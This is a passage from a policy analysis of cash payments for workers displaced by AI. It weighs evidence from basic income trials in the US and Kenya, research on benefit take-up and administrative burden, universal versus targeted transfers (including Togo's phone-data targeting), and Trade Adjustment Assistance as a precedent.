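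*Does Income Affect Health* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and hunger during the first year, but the gain in mental health had disappeared by the second. Recipients used hospitals, emergency rooms and dentists more, and an earlier version of the paper estimated their extra medical spending at about $20 a month. Neither recipients' own reports nor their blood tests showed better physical health, though three years may be too short for extra dental visits to affect blood test results.

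It is unclear why the relief faded. Bartik and colleagues suggest that recipients' sense of financial security slipped partly because they knew the payments would soon end. That can't fully explain the change in stress, because the improvement vanished with at least a year of payments left. People may have got used to the money. Either way, a one-year pilot would have found a benefit that was gone by the end of a three-year one, which is a reason to be careful with the many one-year pilots.

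### Whole villages in Kenya

OpenResearch spread 1,000 recipients over 19 counties, so few of them had neighbors with the same income boost, while GiveDirectly paid everyone in a village. *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomized trials, describes how researchers randomly assigned 295 villages in two Kenyan districts, with 14,474 households, to four groups. In 44 villages, every adult was to get about $0.75 a day for 12 years, enough for the most basic needs. Another 80 villages got payments for two years, according to *Universal Basic Income in Kenya* (Banerjee 2020), the trial's public registration. Adults in 71 villages got one lump sum, and the remaining 100 villages got nothing and served as a comparison group.

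The results appear in *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023). Two of the five economists, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, helped to found GiveDirectly. This is a possible conflict of interest, although random assignment and public registration of the trial make it harder for a founder's hopes to influence the result.

In the villages with 12-year payments, people opened more businesses, mostly outside farming. The businesses' revenue, costs and profits all rose. Adults did not work less in total, but they moved from working for wages to working for themselves.

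The usual worry about paying everyone at once is that shopkeepers will raise prices and take the gain. Where Banerjee and colleagues worked, cash brought in new sellers, who tend to hold prices down. A Kenyan village can also buy goods from the next town. A whole country paying itself a large basic income can't bring in extra sellers and goods as easily, particularly in housing, where supply grows slowly.

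The cash reduced work in Texas and Illinois but not in Kenya, and the most likely reason is that recipients had different options for using it. Many poor villagers have an idea for a stall or a workshop but can't borrow the money to start it. In Dallas, $1,000 a month isn't enough to start a business that pays better than a warehouse job, but it can let someone go a few months without working.

### One payment or many

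The Kenyan trial is the best evidence on whether AI plans should pay people in lump sums or monthly. Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly has said that lump sums beat shorter monthly payments on nearly every measure. Banerjee and colleagues support this for the village economy, where they found that two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects than lump sums. But their comparison covers economic effects, which is narrower than "nearly every measure," and their short payments ran for two years, while Allardice spoke of three at the October 2025 panel.

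His claim also doesn't cover the 12-year payments, which did well. The effects of the lump sums were similar "if not larger." So a monthly payment can do about as much as a lump sum for a village's businesses if it lasts long enough.

When the researchers compared the villages, those promised 12 years of payments had received no more money than those promised two. The main difference was in what people expected. Suppose a woman wants to open a stall that costs $200. Her payment is about $23 a month, so she would have to save all of it for nearly nine months. If she knows that ten more years of payments are coming, she can spend her savings on the stall and count on next month's money for food. If the payments stop next year, she has good reason to keep the savings in case the harvest fails. With a lump sum, she can buy the stall on the first day. Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern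 in much the same way, arguing that useful investments require large sums, that people plan ahead for them, and that poor people find it hard to save or borrow enough.

If that explanation is right, people benefit from a promise they believe even before most of the money arrives. That would favor a dividend people can count on for a decade over one that Congress has to approve each year, as under Sanders's bill. But the evidence comes from villages, and nobody has tested this on American office workers.

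The pandemic tested Kelsey Piper's objection to business grants, that a business is no use if nobody can buy from it. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients lost the income gains from their new businesses during the pandemic, which coincided with the lean season before harvest. They still did modestly better than the comparison villages on hunger, sickness and depression. Once customers disappeared, a grant already spent on stock was little help, while a monthly payment would at least buy food. A lasting slump in demand caused by AI would presumably be worse, because the customers might not come back.

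For rich countries, the choice between a lump sum and monthly payments is more open. Everyone in the OpenResearch trial was paid monthly, so the trial didn't test what $36,000 at once would do. Recipients treated the monthly payments as income to live on. Standard economic theory predicts that someone who gets a temporary $1,000 a month will save about 90% of it, but Vivalt and colleagues found almost no saving. They note that studies of lottery winners usually assume winners save much of a large prize, and they suspect that a large sum may prompt people to think about investing in a way that monthly payments don't. Lottery players are older and richer than the trial's recipients, which could also explain the difference.

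A worker who has lost a career might want both monthly payments and a lump sum. Nadine, the call center worker from the earlier example, has rent due every month, and a lump sum would have to last until she finds work. But if she wanted to retrain as a nurse, $600 a month would not cover the fees.

### Smaller American pilots

OpenResearch's trial was unusually large. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty were randomized trials with published results on employment, and on average the cash raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. That average seems to contradict OpenResearch's result, but only four of the 30 trials gave money to 500 people or more, and estimates from small trials vary widely around the true effect.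 Other trials also tended to pay less than OpenResearch's. Vivalt and colleagues cite two that found no effect on employment, one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid up to $400 a month and one that paid new mothers $333 a month.

*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), by the campaign group Economic Security Project, concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. Its sources include participants' own accounts and studies without random assignment. Many pilots began during the pandemic, when unemployment was high, and many of their participants would have found work as the economy recovered, even without the cash.

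A guaranteed income pilot in Ann Arbor, Michigan, was too small to settle much. The University of Michigan paid $528 a month to 100 low- and moderate-income residents who freelanced, did gig work or ran tiny businesses, and $25 a month to another 100. Unemployment insurance tends to leave out such workers. *Guaranteed Income to Grow Ann Arbor* (Seefeldt, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between the groups after a year in whether people had trouble affording food, keeping a home or paying for utilities. In both groups, around 60% worried about food or ran out of it.

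Recipients nonetheless spoke in interviews of relief and room to breathe, and 19% saved part of the money. Some said the fear of losing health insurance or food aid had kept them from growing their businesses. These accounts and the statistical results can both be true, because with 100 people in each group, a gap in food insecurity would need to be about 14 percentage points wide to count as statistically significant. The trial could easily miss a real benefit. But only recipients could describe what the $528 meant to them, and grateful recipients may overstate how much the money helped. The payments ended in December 2025, and the researchers planned a final report on both years by the end of 2026.

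### The limits of trials as evidence

Staff worked hard to find the people they paid. For the OpenResearch trial, they mailed invitations to addresses that a commercial data firm had identified as likely to be eligible, and sent some households as many as four reminders. They gave people gift cards of up to $20 for filling in the first form, and opened online bank accounts for the 348 people who had none. Take-up of the $1,000 was therefore excellent, as Vivalt and colleagues noted in their September 2025 version, but it doesn't show how many people would take up a national program.

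The nonprofits also left out people on disability benefits or in subsidized housing, because the cash could have made them lose that help. Illinois legislators passed a law to protect participants' other benefits. A national program could not simply leave such people out, and it would need to settle how the new payment fits with everyone's existing benefits.

Donors paid for both trials, so neither includes net payers such as the engineer in the earlier example. Higher taxes might lead her to work less, or to work more to make up the loss, and a study of low-income recipients can't show which. The 4 cents of lost tax per dollar that Vivalt and colleagues calculated covers recipients only. Because the money came from donors, the trials also didn't test whether a levy on AI companies or a fund of their shares is the better source.

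Outside funding may also change how recipients respond politically. Advocates of universal payments hope that recipients will vote to keep them. Miller, in *New Research*, reports that the cash in the OpenResearch trial left recipients' political participation unchanged and their views largely unchanged. But the cash was a tax-free gift from a charity, so recipients had no politician to thank for it or to blame for ending it.

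The known end date is the limitation that matters most for the dispute about work. The nonprofits reminded recipients of it five times, starting a year before the last payment. In the final year recipients looked harder for jobs, and in some of the last quarters the gap in employment between them and the control group was no longer distinguishable from zero. Both this and the growth of the effect over most of the three years suggest that a permanent income would reduce work more. In Kenya, though, the promise of longer-lasting payments led to more business activity and no fall in total work. For a rich country, 4 points is best read as a rough estimate of the effect of a three-year payment of this size on people of this age, and it is probably too low for a permanent payment.

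Few of the recipients had lost a career to automation. The Americans were about 30 years old on average, 58% had a job when they enrolled, and one in five had a bachelor's degree. Wages for low-paid workers were rising fast during the trial. Recipients mostly chose whether to work, and the cash came on top of their earnings. A 50-year-old customer service manager who lost her job as her occupation shrank would have to live on the payment, and $1,000 a month is a small part of what she used to earn. If she has no jobs to turn down, the finding that cash makes people slightly less likely to work hardly matters. How she would spend her days and whether her health would hold up matter much more, and the trials provide almost no evidence on either.

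## Why people miss money they are entitled to

The OpenResearch team handled much of the claiming process for its participants. National programs usually leave that process to claimants, many of whom never finish it. According to the journal Health Affairs (2020), take-up of targeted benefits in the United States was roughly 30% to 80%, compared with almost 100% for Social Security, the federal pension.

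### The decision to claim

Economists usually start from the rule that a person claims a payment when p × B is greater than C, where B is the amount, p is the chance she gives herself of getting it, and C is the cost of claiming it, including her effort. People rarely make this calculation exactly, but Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, note that the rule often describes a whole population well.

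*Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) divides the burden of claiming a payment into three parts. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a payment exists and what its rules are. For Nadine, that includes working out whether the office would count her layoff as caused by AI. Compliance costs are the time and effort spent on forms, payslips and interviews. Psychological costs are the stress and shame of dealing with the office. "I have to prove that I'm sick," one American told CBS News in 2026 about keeping her food aid. Researchers know least about the psychological costs. *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink et al., 2026) found that few studies have tried to isolate the effect of stigma, and that their results conflict.

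The rule explains why fewer eligible people claim small payments. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a payment, and the burden of claiming it, with time and worry counted in dollars, ranges evenly from almost nothing to $1,000. If the payment is worth $200 and everyone is sure of getting it, about 200 people claim. If it is worth $800, about 800 claim, even though the form is the same. If people think only half of all claims succeed, the numbers fall to 100 and 400. Displacement insurance is especially prone to this problem because claimants can't know how the office will judge the reason for their job loss.

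Americans entitled to less food aid are less likely to claim it. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, gives poor households a monthly sum to spend on groceries, and the sum shrinks as income rises. In *Trends in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Participation Rates*, Vigil and Rahimi (2024) estimated that 34% of people entitled to the minimum benefit or less took part in the 2022 fiscal year. The share was 38% among people entitled to no more than a quarter of the maximum, 60% among those entitled to between a quarter and a half, and 87% in the next band up. The size of the benefit doesn't explain all of this gap, since people entitled to little have higher incomes and may feel they can manage without it.

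Overall take-up that year was 88%, the highest on record. Pandemic measures had raised the benefit and allowed states to skip interviews and check recipients less often, so people got more money for less effort. Estimated take-up in the months before the pandemic was 81%, but that was probably too low, which would make the true rise smaller.

By the same logic, if everyone had to apply for the $86 a month that Sanders's fund might pay each person, as people do for food aid, many would not claim it. Far fewer would fail to claim Nadine's $600.

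### Paying from tax records

A government can remove most of the burden of claiming by paying people automatically, as the United States did during the pandemic. In 2020, the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency, automatically sent a first payment of $1,200 per adult plus $500 per child to people who filed tax returns or already received certain federal benefits, such as Social Security. According to *Stimulus Checks* (2022), a summary by the US Government Accountability Office, three rounds of payments and the monthly child payments of 2021 came to $931 billion, and the three rounds reached about 165 million Americans.

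The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, estimated in 2020 that the automatic method missed about 12 million adults and children in households with too little income to have to file a tax return. A well-paid engineer therefore got the money without doing anything, while someone with almost no income had to hear about it and send in a form. GAO listed others who were likely to have trouble, including people who were homeless, had no bank account or had limited internet access.

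In 2020 the IRS used other records to find and send letters to about 9 million people who might be eligible and had not filed. In May 2021 the Treasury's inspector general for taxes identified up to 10 million people who might still be owed money. The two counts were made separately and overlap to an unknown degree, so they don't show how many people claimed money because of the letters. GAO reported that, as of June 2022, the IRS planned no more outreach, and people with little or no income had until November 15 of that year to file a simplified return.

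If an AI payout relied on tax returns, it would miss more and more of the people for whom it mattered most, unless benefit offices and other agencies could add them to the list. People who lose their jobs, and young people who never find one, are the most likely to stop filing or never start.

### A short claim in South Korea

South Korea required people to claim a payment and still reached almost everyone. In July 2025 its government offered every individual, whatever their income, vouchers worth at least 150,000 won (about $108), according to Asia News Network's *South Korea kicks off US$10 billion coupon programme to spur spending* (2025). The vouchers were meant to revive local businesses, so recipients could spend them only in certain places. People claimed online or in person and received the money the next day, according to Financial News' *First Day of Application for Livelihood Recovery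 Consumption Coupons* (2025). On the first day, online claims outnumbered in-person claims by more than ten to one.

Within a week, 78.4% of the population had claimed the consumption coupons, according to Financial News' *78.4% of Consumption Coupons Applied in the First Week* (2025). That was 24 percentage points higher than for a similar payment in 2020 and 10 points higher than for one in 2021. By the September deadline, 98.96% had claimed. Asia Business Daily's *33,000 Vulnerable Individuals Miss Out on Consumption Coupons* reported that 527,563 of 50.6 million people had not claimed, including about 33,000 from socially or economically vulnerable groups. Officials had gone to people's homes to take claims, and some of those who didn't claim may not have wanted the coupons.

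South Korea's vouchers were worth a one-off $108, less than a year of the minimum American food benefit, which was $20 a month in most states in 2022. Yet nearly everyone in South Korea claimed them, while only about a third of Americans entitled to the minimum or less took the food aid. The main reason is probably that the vouchers were easier to claim. South Koreans didn't have to prove their income, and every resident already had a national registration number, so an official only had to check that the claimant was the person on the list. Publicity must have helped too, because people are likely to hear about a payment that goes to everyone. Shame was presumably no obstacle, since the neighbors were claiming as well.

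The registration system also let the ministry count exactly how many people had not claimed, while American officials could only estimate how many they had failed to reach. Because claimants said where to send the money, the government didn't need an up-to-date account number for each of them beforehand, as it would for an automatic payment. By the eleventh day, 32 million of the 45.5 million claimants had chosen to receive the vouchers on a credit or debit card, according to Asia Business Daily's *90 Percent of Public Apply for Consumption Coupon*.

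### Applications with documents

Food aid is at the other extreme. Applicants typically have to submit a form, prove their income and complete an interview with a caseworker. In 2018 and 2019, Los Angeles County approved 43.5% of applications, according to *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. It refused 33.7% because of a missed interview and 8.3% because proof of income was missing. It found only 6.5% ineligible. Nobody knows how many of the people who missed a step would have qualified, but the county turned away about six times as many applicants for missed interviews or missing paperwork as for being ineligible.

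*Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 65,000 Los Angeles applicants. Letting some of them call for their interview when it suited them, instead of waiting for a caseworker to call at a set time, raised approvals by 6 percentage points. *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, which linked food aid records to credit reports, found that households denied on procedural grounds ended up with more debt, more missed payments and lower credit scores.

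Making it easier to send documents did much less. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government unit that tests public programs, reports in *Decreasing Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program denial rates with a text campaign* that missing documents accounted for 57% of denials for procedural reasons in a large southern state. In late 2023, the unit and its partners randomly assigned 34,465 online applicants to two groups. One group got plain text-message reminders to send their documents, and the other got reminders with a personal link to a new uploader that needed no password and accepted photos from a phone.

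The final analysis covered 33,574 people. Refusals for incomplete information fell by 1.1 percentage points from 21.1%, but enrollment was 43.8% with the link and 43.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because of a technical error, most people got only two of the seven planned messages. The Office of Evaluation Sciences doubts that this explains the result, because 30.6% of the group with the link used the uploader. It suggests that some people who now finished their applications turned out not to qualify. The share found ineligible rose by about half a point, which fits that explanation but could also be due to chance. Both groups got texts, so the trial can't show what texting alone does. Applicants who submit their documents must also still complete an interview.

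These trials involved people who had already applied, whereas *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied people who had not. The study covered about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who were not getting food aid but probably qualified, because they were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. A third got a letter and a reminder postcard telling them they were likely to be eligible. Another third got nearly the same letter with the number of a nonprofit whose staff would fill in the application by phone and help collect the documents. The rest got no mailing.

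After nine months, 6% of the people who got nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got information and 18% of those who were also offered help. Information cost about $20 for each extra person enrolled, and information with help cost about $60. The additional enrollments that came from the help therefore cost roughly $90 each, well below the average benefit of about $1,500 a year for elderly recipients. But only 30% of people called after getting either letter, so most of those offered help by phone never received it, and 82% of them did not enroll.

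Automatic enrollment avoids that problem by using information the state already has. Some American states let elderly people on Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment to people with very low incomes, join food aid through a combined process. *Transaction Costs and the Take-up of Social Safety Net Programs* (Kleinman, 2024) found that this raised take-up by 3.75 percentage points, or about 18%, and that versions with automatic enrollment worked best.

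### Who gives up

Some economists think the effort of claiming helps a program direct money to people who need it without having to measure incomes perfectly. If a form takes ten hours, a lawyer may decide his time is worth more than the payment, while someone out of work fills it in. On this view, making claims easier can waste money on people who don't need it.

The Pennsylvania trial gives this argument some support. People who enrolled because of a letter were less sick than those who enrolled without one. They also had higher incomes and so were entitled to smaller benefits, which means the barriers had kept out people who were somewhat better off. However, the 70% who never called looked needier than those who did, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's estimates suggest that the needier people are, the more they underestimate what they would gain from enrolling. A cheap letter may therefore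 reach the better-off among those missing out but not the worst-off.

In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied areas where the government closed Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability payments. Applications fell by 10% but the number of people receiving payments fell by 16%. Contrary to the screening argument, then, the people who gave up were, on the whole, more likely to have qualified than those who carried on. The number of recipients fell most among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

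Checks on people who already get a benefit may have mixed effects. Unrath (2024) used the enrollment histories of all California's food aid recipients from 2005 to 2023 and found that regular reporting rules drove out better-off recipients at higher rates. Yet most households that left were eligible both before and after leaving, and the checks cost so much to run that he recommends fewer of them. Kleinman (2026), in a later draft of her paper, calls the dispute unresolved, which is fair. The answer seems to depend on which hurdle a program uses and whom it serves.

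Work requirements are a current example. Cook, Cox and East (2026), in *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, compared adults on either side of age 50, when an exemption began, and found that the requirements increased refusals, both on procedural grounds and overall. A 2025 law extended these rules. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the number of people on food aid fell by 5.5 million, or 13%, to 36.1 million, according to an analysis cited by Castro (2026) in *Millions of children lose SNAP benefits as Medicaid changes loom*. Unemployment stayed near 4%, so a better job market is unlikely to be the main reason, but the Trump administration disputes that the law is to blame. The law also narrowed eligibility, and the total doesn't separate people who became ineligible from people who gave up on the paperwork.

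Screening by effort works badly when payments are large, whatever its merits for food aid. Nadine's colleague Carl has an inheritance and could claim the same $7,200 a year. If he values his free time at $50 an hour, the office would have to demand 144 hours a year to put him off. Nadine values hers at about $20 an hour, the rate she used to earn, so she would still claim, as the theory predicts. But she would spend 18 working days a year on it, and that time would be worth two-fifths of her payment. A tax on Carl's inheritance income would serve the same purpose without taking any of Nadine's time or money.

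### Which plans can avoid the form

The great advantage of a universal cash floor or a public-fund dividend is that nobody has to prove a loss or a low income. The office can pay people automatically if it already has a list of everyone and working account details for each person. The United States had neither in 2020, and tax returns combined with federal benefit records still left out millions of its poorest residents. Until such a list exists, a short claim form, with home visits to people who don't submit one, as in South Korea, would probably reach more of these residents.

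Sanders's bill leaves Congress to decide whether to pay people automatically or require them to claim the money. Alaska, whose oil fund is the nearest precedent, makes residents apply every year. An annual application would burden recipients, and there is little reason to require one for a payment without conditions.

Displacement insurance can't avoid the problem so easily, because the office has to find out that somebody has lost work. It could spot many cases in the payroll records that employers already file with the states, and enroll people when their wages stopped. That would work better for a scheme that covers any lost job, since payroll records don't show why a job ended. Most freelancers would still have to apply. Herd and Moynihan (2020), in *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19*, argue more broadly that governments should do this work instead of claimants, with Social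 Security as a model. Employers report a worker's wages to the government throughout her career, so the office already has most of the information it needs when she retires.

The claims process is least of an obstacle for lump-sum grants, because a person goes through it once for a large sum and a charity such as GiveDirectly usually comes to her. Monthly insurance with regular eligibility checks makes her repeat the process, and she can lose the money at any check. AI agents may soon make all of these claims easier by finding the entitlement, filling in the form and following up with the office, but they can't supply a document that doesn't exist or a bank account the user doesn't have.

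## Paying everyone or choosing who gets paid

Paying everyone spares people from having to apply, but it means smaller payments from a fixed budget. Hanna and Olken (2018) argue in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* that in poor countries, spreading the money thinly usually hurts the poor more than officials' mistakes in choosing whom to pay.

### A village with 2,000 to spend

Suppose a village has 100 people, 20 of whom are poor and live on 100 a month each. A cash program has 2,000 a month to give out. A universal payment gives everyone 20, which raises each poor person's income to 120. A targeted payment gives 100 to each of 20 people whom officials choose, but only 14 of them are poor. Those 14 now have 200 a month, and the six poor people whom the officials missed still have 100, an exclusion error of 30%.

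To compare the two results, economists need a measure that gives extra money more weight when it goes to people who have less. A common choice is the logarithm of income, which counts every doubling of income as an equal gain. On this measure, the universal payment is worth ln(120/100), or 0.182, to each of the 20 poor people, for a total of 3.65. The targeted payment is worth ln(200/100), or 0.693, to each of 14 people, for a total of 9.70.

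Targeting therefore does much better here, and it would still do better if the officials made many more mistakes. The small payment is worth 26% as much to a poor person as the large one (0.182 divided by 0.693), so targeting comes out ahead whenever it reaches more than 26% of the poor, which means an exclusion error below about 74%. Drawing 20 names from a hat would reach four of the 20 poor people on average, an error of 80%, so the officials only have to do slightly better than chance.

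The limit on exclusion error is stricter if we give more weight to the people left with nothing. Economists set this weight with a number called relative risk aversion. At 1, the value of an income is its logarithm, and higher numbers put more weight on the lowest incomes. Hanna and Olken mainly use 3, which makes the value of an income y equal to −1/(2y²). By that measure, the small payment is worth 41% as much as the large one, and targeting does worse than paying everyone once exclusion error passes about 59%.

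The calculation leaves out what the other 80 people gain. If each of them lives on 400, counting their gains lowers the first limit from 74% to about 67%. The calculation also assumes that everyone the officials choose gets the money. If only 60% of the 14 poor people chosen claimed it, about eight would be paid, roughly the break-even point at a risk aversion of 3. Finally, it assumes a fixed budget, although voters may be willing to spend more on a payment they receive themselves.

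The size of the budget matters most for AI. With ten times as much money, the universal payment would be 200 and the targeted one 1,000. The limit on exclusion error would fall to about 54% on the logarithmic measure, and to only 10% at a risk aversion of 3. An agency with that much money would sensibly choose more than 20 people, which would weaken the result. But a large universal payment already raises poor people's incomes a lot, so wrongly leaving someone out does more harm by comparison.

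### Estimating income from a roof and a fridge

Hanna and Olken tested the argument on Indonesia and Peru, where 87.5% and 79% of workers earned too little to pay income tax, so the government had no record of their incomes. In such countries officials often go from door to door and record things that are hard to hide, such as the material of the roof or whether there is a fridge. Statisticians use a separate survey that also measured spending to work out how well each item predicts spending, then score every household. Economists call this a proxy means test, and at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

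The two economists used survey data on about 264,000 Indonesian and 46,000 Peruvian households. They built the formulas on half of the households and tested them on the other half, comparing each prediction with what the household spent. The formulas explained between 53% and 66% of the variation in spending. To reach 80% of the intended recipients, a program would also have had to pay between 22% and 31% of the people above the line.

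In both Indonesia and Peru, the best use of the country's actual budget was a narrow program with large payments. It would have paid 19% of Indonesians and 18% of Peruvians, and missed 58% and 52% of the people it was meant for. An estimated quarter of the recipients would have been outside the target group. The program would still have done more good than an equal payment to everyone, whether risk aversion was set at 1 or 5. Dropping the selection would have saved very little, because it cost only 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru.

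Actual errors are probably larger. The simulation treats each household's situation as fixed, but people move in and out of poverty, and both countries surveyed households only about every three years. It also leaves out how arbitrary the result looks to the people involved. Hanna and Olken found that when a program covers a middling share of the population, a household gets a different decision from others with nearly the same income about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia. Villagers can't check the decision, because governments keep the formula secret to stop people from hiding assets such as televisions. In Colombia, as the formula became known, unusually many households began to report scores just below the cutoff.

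In an Indonesian experiment by Hanna, Olken and colleagues, villagers met to decide which of their neighbors needed the money. They did only slightly worse than the formula at finding people with low spending, and they liked the method much better. In another experiment, households had to apply in person, which took about three hours, before officials scored them. The recipients were about 20% poorer than those selected by automatic scoring, because better-off people expected to be rejected and didn't apply. Requiring effort screened people better here than it did when American Social Security offices closed, perhaps because the effort was small and a test followed it.

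A much larger study supports targeting in general, but not everywhere. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) used surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, to estimate the cheapest transfers that would cut the countries' poverty rate from 13% to 1%. If payments were based on characteristics that officials can verify, they would cost $211 billion a year, or 19% of the cost of paying everyone an income equal to the poverty line. With perfect knowledge of who was poor, the cost would fall by about three-quarters. In some of the poorest countries, however, paying everyone would cost little more than targeting, since most people there would qualify anyway.

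*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that machine learning can predict living standards more accurately than older formulas, but that this often improves the choice of who gets paid only modestly.

### Phone records in Togo

Togo tried machine learning when it had no list of poor households. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 lockdowns, its government launched Novissi, a cash program that let people enroll and receive payments on a basic mobile phone. At first it paid informal workers around the capital. To extend it to the countryside, the government worked with GiveDirectly and a team of researchers. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method they used.

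The team used satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest districts. It then surveyed phone users and trained a model to predict from their phone records how poor they were. The government had money for 29% of the people in those cantons, so the team compared methods by how many of the poorest 29% each would miss. It also simulated a national program using an earlier household survey.

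| Method of choosing | Exclusion error, rural program | Exclusion error, simulated national program |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on their phones | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
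| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Household-goods formula | No data | 37% |

Phone records identified the poorest people better than any other method the government could have used in the rural program, but they still missed more than half of them. The original rule did worse than a lottery because it was designed for city workers who couldn't work because of the lockdown. The household-goods formula would have done best nationally if Togo had had a recent survey of every household. The rural figures are also less certain than they look, because the phone survey didn't measure spending and Aiken and colleagues had to judge the model against another estimate of poverty.

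All the methods could still do better than an equal payment to everyone on Hanna and Olken's measure, if the government paid the right number of people. The rural budget was $4 million for about 154,000 registered people, so an equal share would have been about $26 each.

A table of the model's errors understates how many people dropped out before it scored them. Only about 40% of the voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. In rural Togo, 71% of men had a phone but only 33% of women did. The share of correct choices also fell by 10% to 14% when the model or phone records were 18 months out of date, which eliminated most of the model's advantage over paying everyone in the poorest areas.

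That weakness would matter a lot for job losses from AI. A call center worker in Manila who lost her job last month still has her fridge and tiled floor, so a formula would count her as well off for years. Aiken and colleagues suggest that phone data might one day show whose spending has just dropped sharply. Even if this worked, it would identify people who had become poorer for any reason, while many displacement plans are meant only for people hurt by AI.

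### Insurance for jobs lost to trade

The United States has run a similar program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Trade Adjustment Assistance began in 1962 and closed to new groups of workers in 2022. It generally gave recipients more than other unemployed people got, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). A group of workers, or their union, employer or state, petitioned the Department of Labor, whose investigators decided whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs.

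Workers in an approved group could get training and, while enrolled, income support. Together with ordinary unemployment insurance, the support lasted up to 130 weeks. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could get wage insurance, which paid half the difference in wages for two years, up to $10,000 in total. In the 2021 fiscal year, the Department of Labor approved 801 petitions covering 107,454 workers. About half of that year's participants received training, and 11% collected wage insurance.

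The program seems to have helped those it reached. Petitions went more or less at random to investigators, some of whom approved more of them than others, so *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* could fairly compare similar workers who got different answers. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, although the yearly gain had faded away by the end. One flaw in the program is that whether a laid-off worker got this help depended partly on which investigator handled the petition.

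A test of cause is also easy to tighten. In 1981, after the program had grown quickly, Congress replaced "contributed importantly" with "substantial cause," as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts. Imports now had to matter at least as much as any other cause. Suppose Nadine's call center cuts 100 jobs, 60 because it lost a large client and 40 because software took over the calls. If the same two tests applied to AI, she would pass the looser one and fail the stricter one, with no change in what had happened to her. (By 2022 the looser wording was back.)

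In July 2021 the program stopped accepting new petitions from service workers and dropped most factory workers whose jobs had moved to countries without a US trade agreement, such as China. A year later it stopped approving anyone new. The House twice passed bills that would have extended it to 2028, but neither extension became law. Congress had usually renewed the program as part of a bargain over freer trade, and it made the last such bargain in 2015, which probably helps explain why it let the program lapse.

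Petitions kept arriving, and by March 2025, 1,147 were pending, covering 192,296 workers, according to the Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025). Several came from groups at call center companies. About 1,900 workers at an Electrolux plant in Tennessee had already been approved, but they lost their eligibility for help because they were still employed when the deadline passed.

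### Proving that AI took a job

Investigators had better evidence of job losses from trade than they would have for AI. Customs agencies record imports, and investigators can locate a factory that has moved to Mexico. A firm that adopts AI may only buy a software subscription. The software may do a fifth of everyone's work, so the manager doesn't replace the next person who leaves. Any evidence of this would be in the firm's own records.

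Firms may also have a reason to understate their use of AI, because companies that use more of it would contribute more under the insurance plan from AI Frontiers. By contrast, employers lost nothing by supporting their workers' petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which was federally funded, and could even file the petitions themselves. The AI Frontiers plan contains no test for whether AI caused a particular job loss.

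One way around this is to judge occupations instead of people. The Century Foundation, a US think tank, has proposed extending Trade Adjustment Assistance to automation. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations and consider it alongside information about each layoff. Nadine would then have much less to prove. But officials would need to update the list as fast as AI changes, and a worker whose occupation wasn't on it yet would have as much to prove as before.

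A list of people who lost their jobs to AI leaves out those who never got one. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 new graduates in some field would have found work without AI, but only 730 do. AI kept 170 of the 270 unemployed graduates from getting a job, but no record shows which ones. Under a strict test, each graduate would have to prove that an employer would have hired them without AI, which nobody can do. If the government pays all 270, exclusion error is zero and inclusion error is 37%, because 100 of them would have been out of work anyway. If it pays only people who lost a job, it misses all 170.

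Paying the 270 people is better, because the 100 extra recipients are young people without work and it is hard to see what the public gains by turning them away.

### Paying on any loss, or taxing it back

Many people who favor targeting would accept this and stop asking why someone lost their job. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, has pointed to a proposal to help displaced workers "regardless of sector or cause of job loss." Without that question to settle, the office could pay sooner, and Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) lists speed among its three principles for helping people adjust. But the same budget would have to cover everyone who loses work, so each person would get less unless the government spent more. Graduates would still need a separate rule, such as a payment to anyone under 30 who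 has looked for work for six months, or a small universal payment like the one in Marinescu's design.

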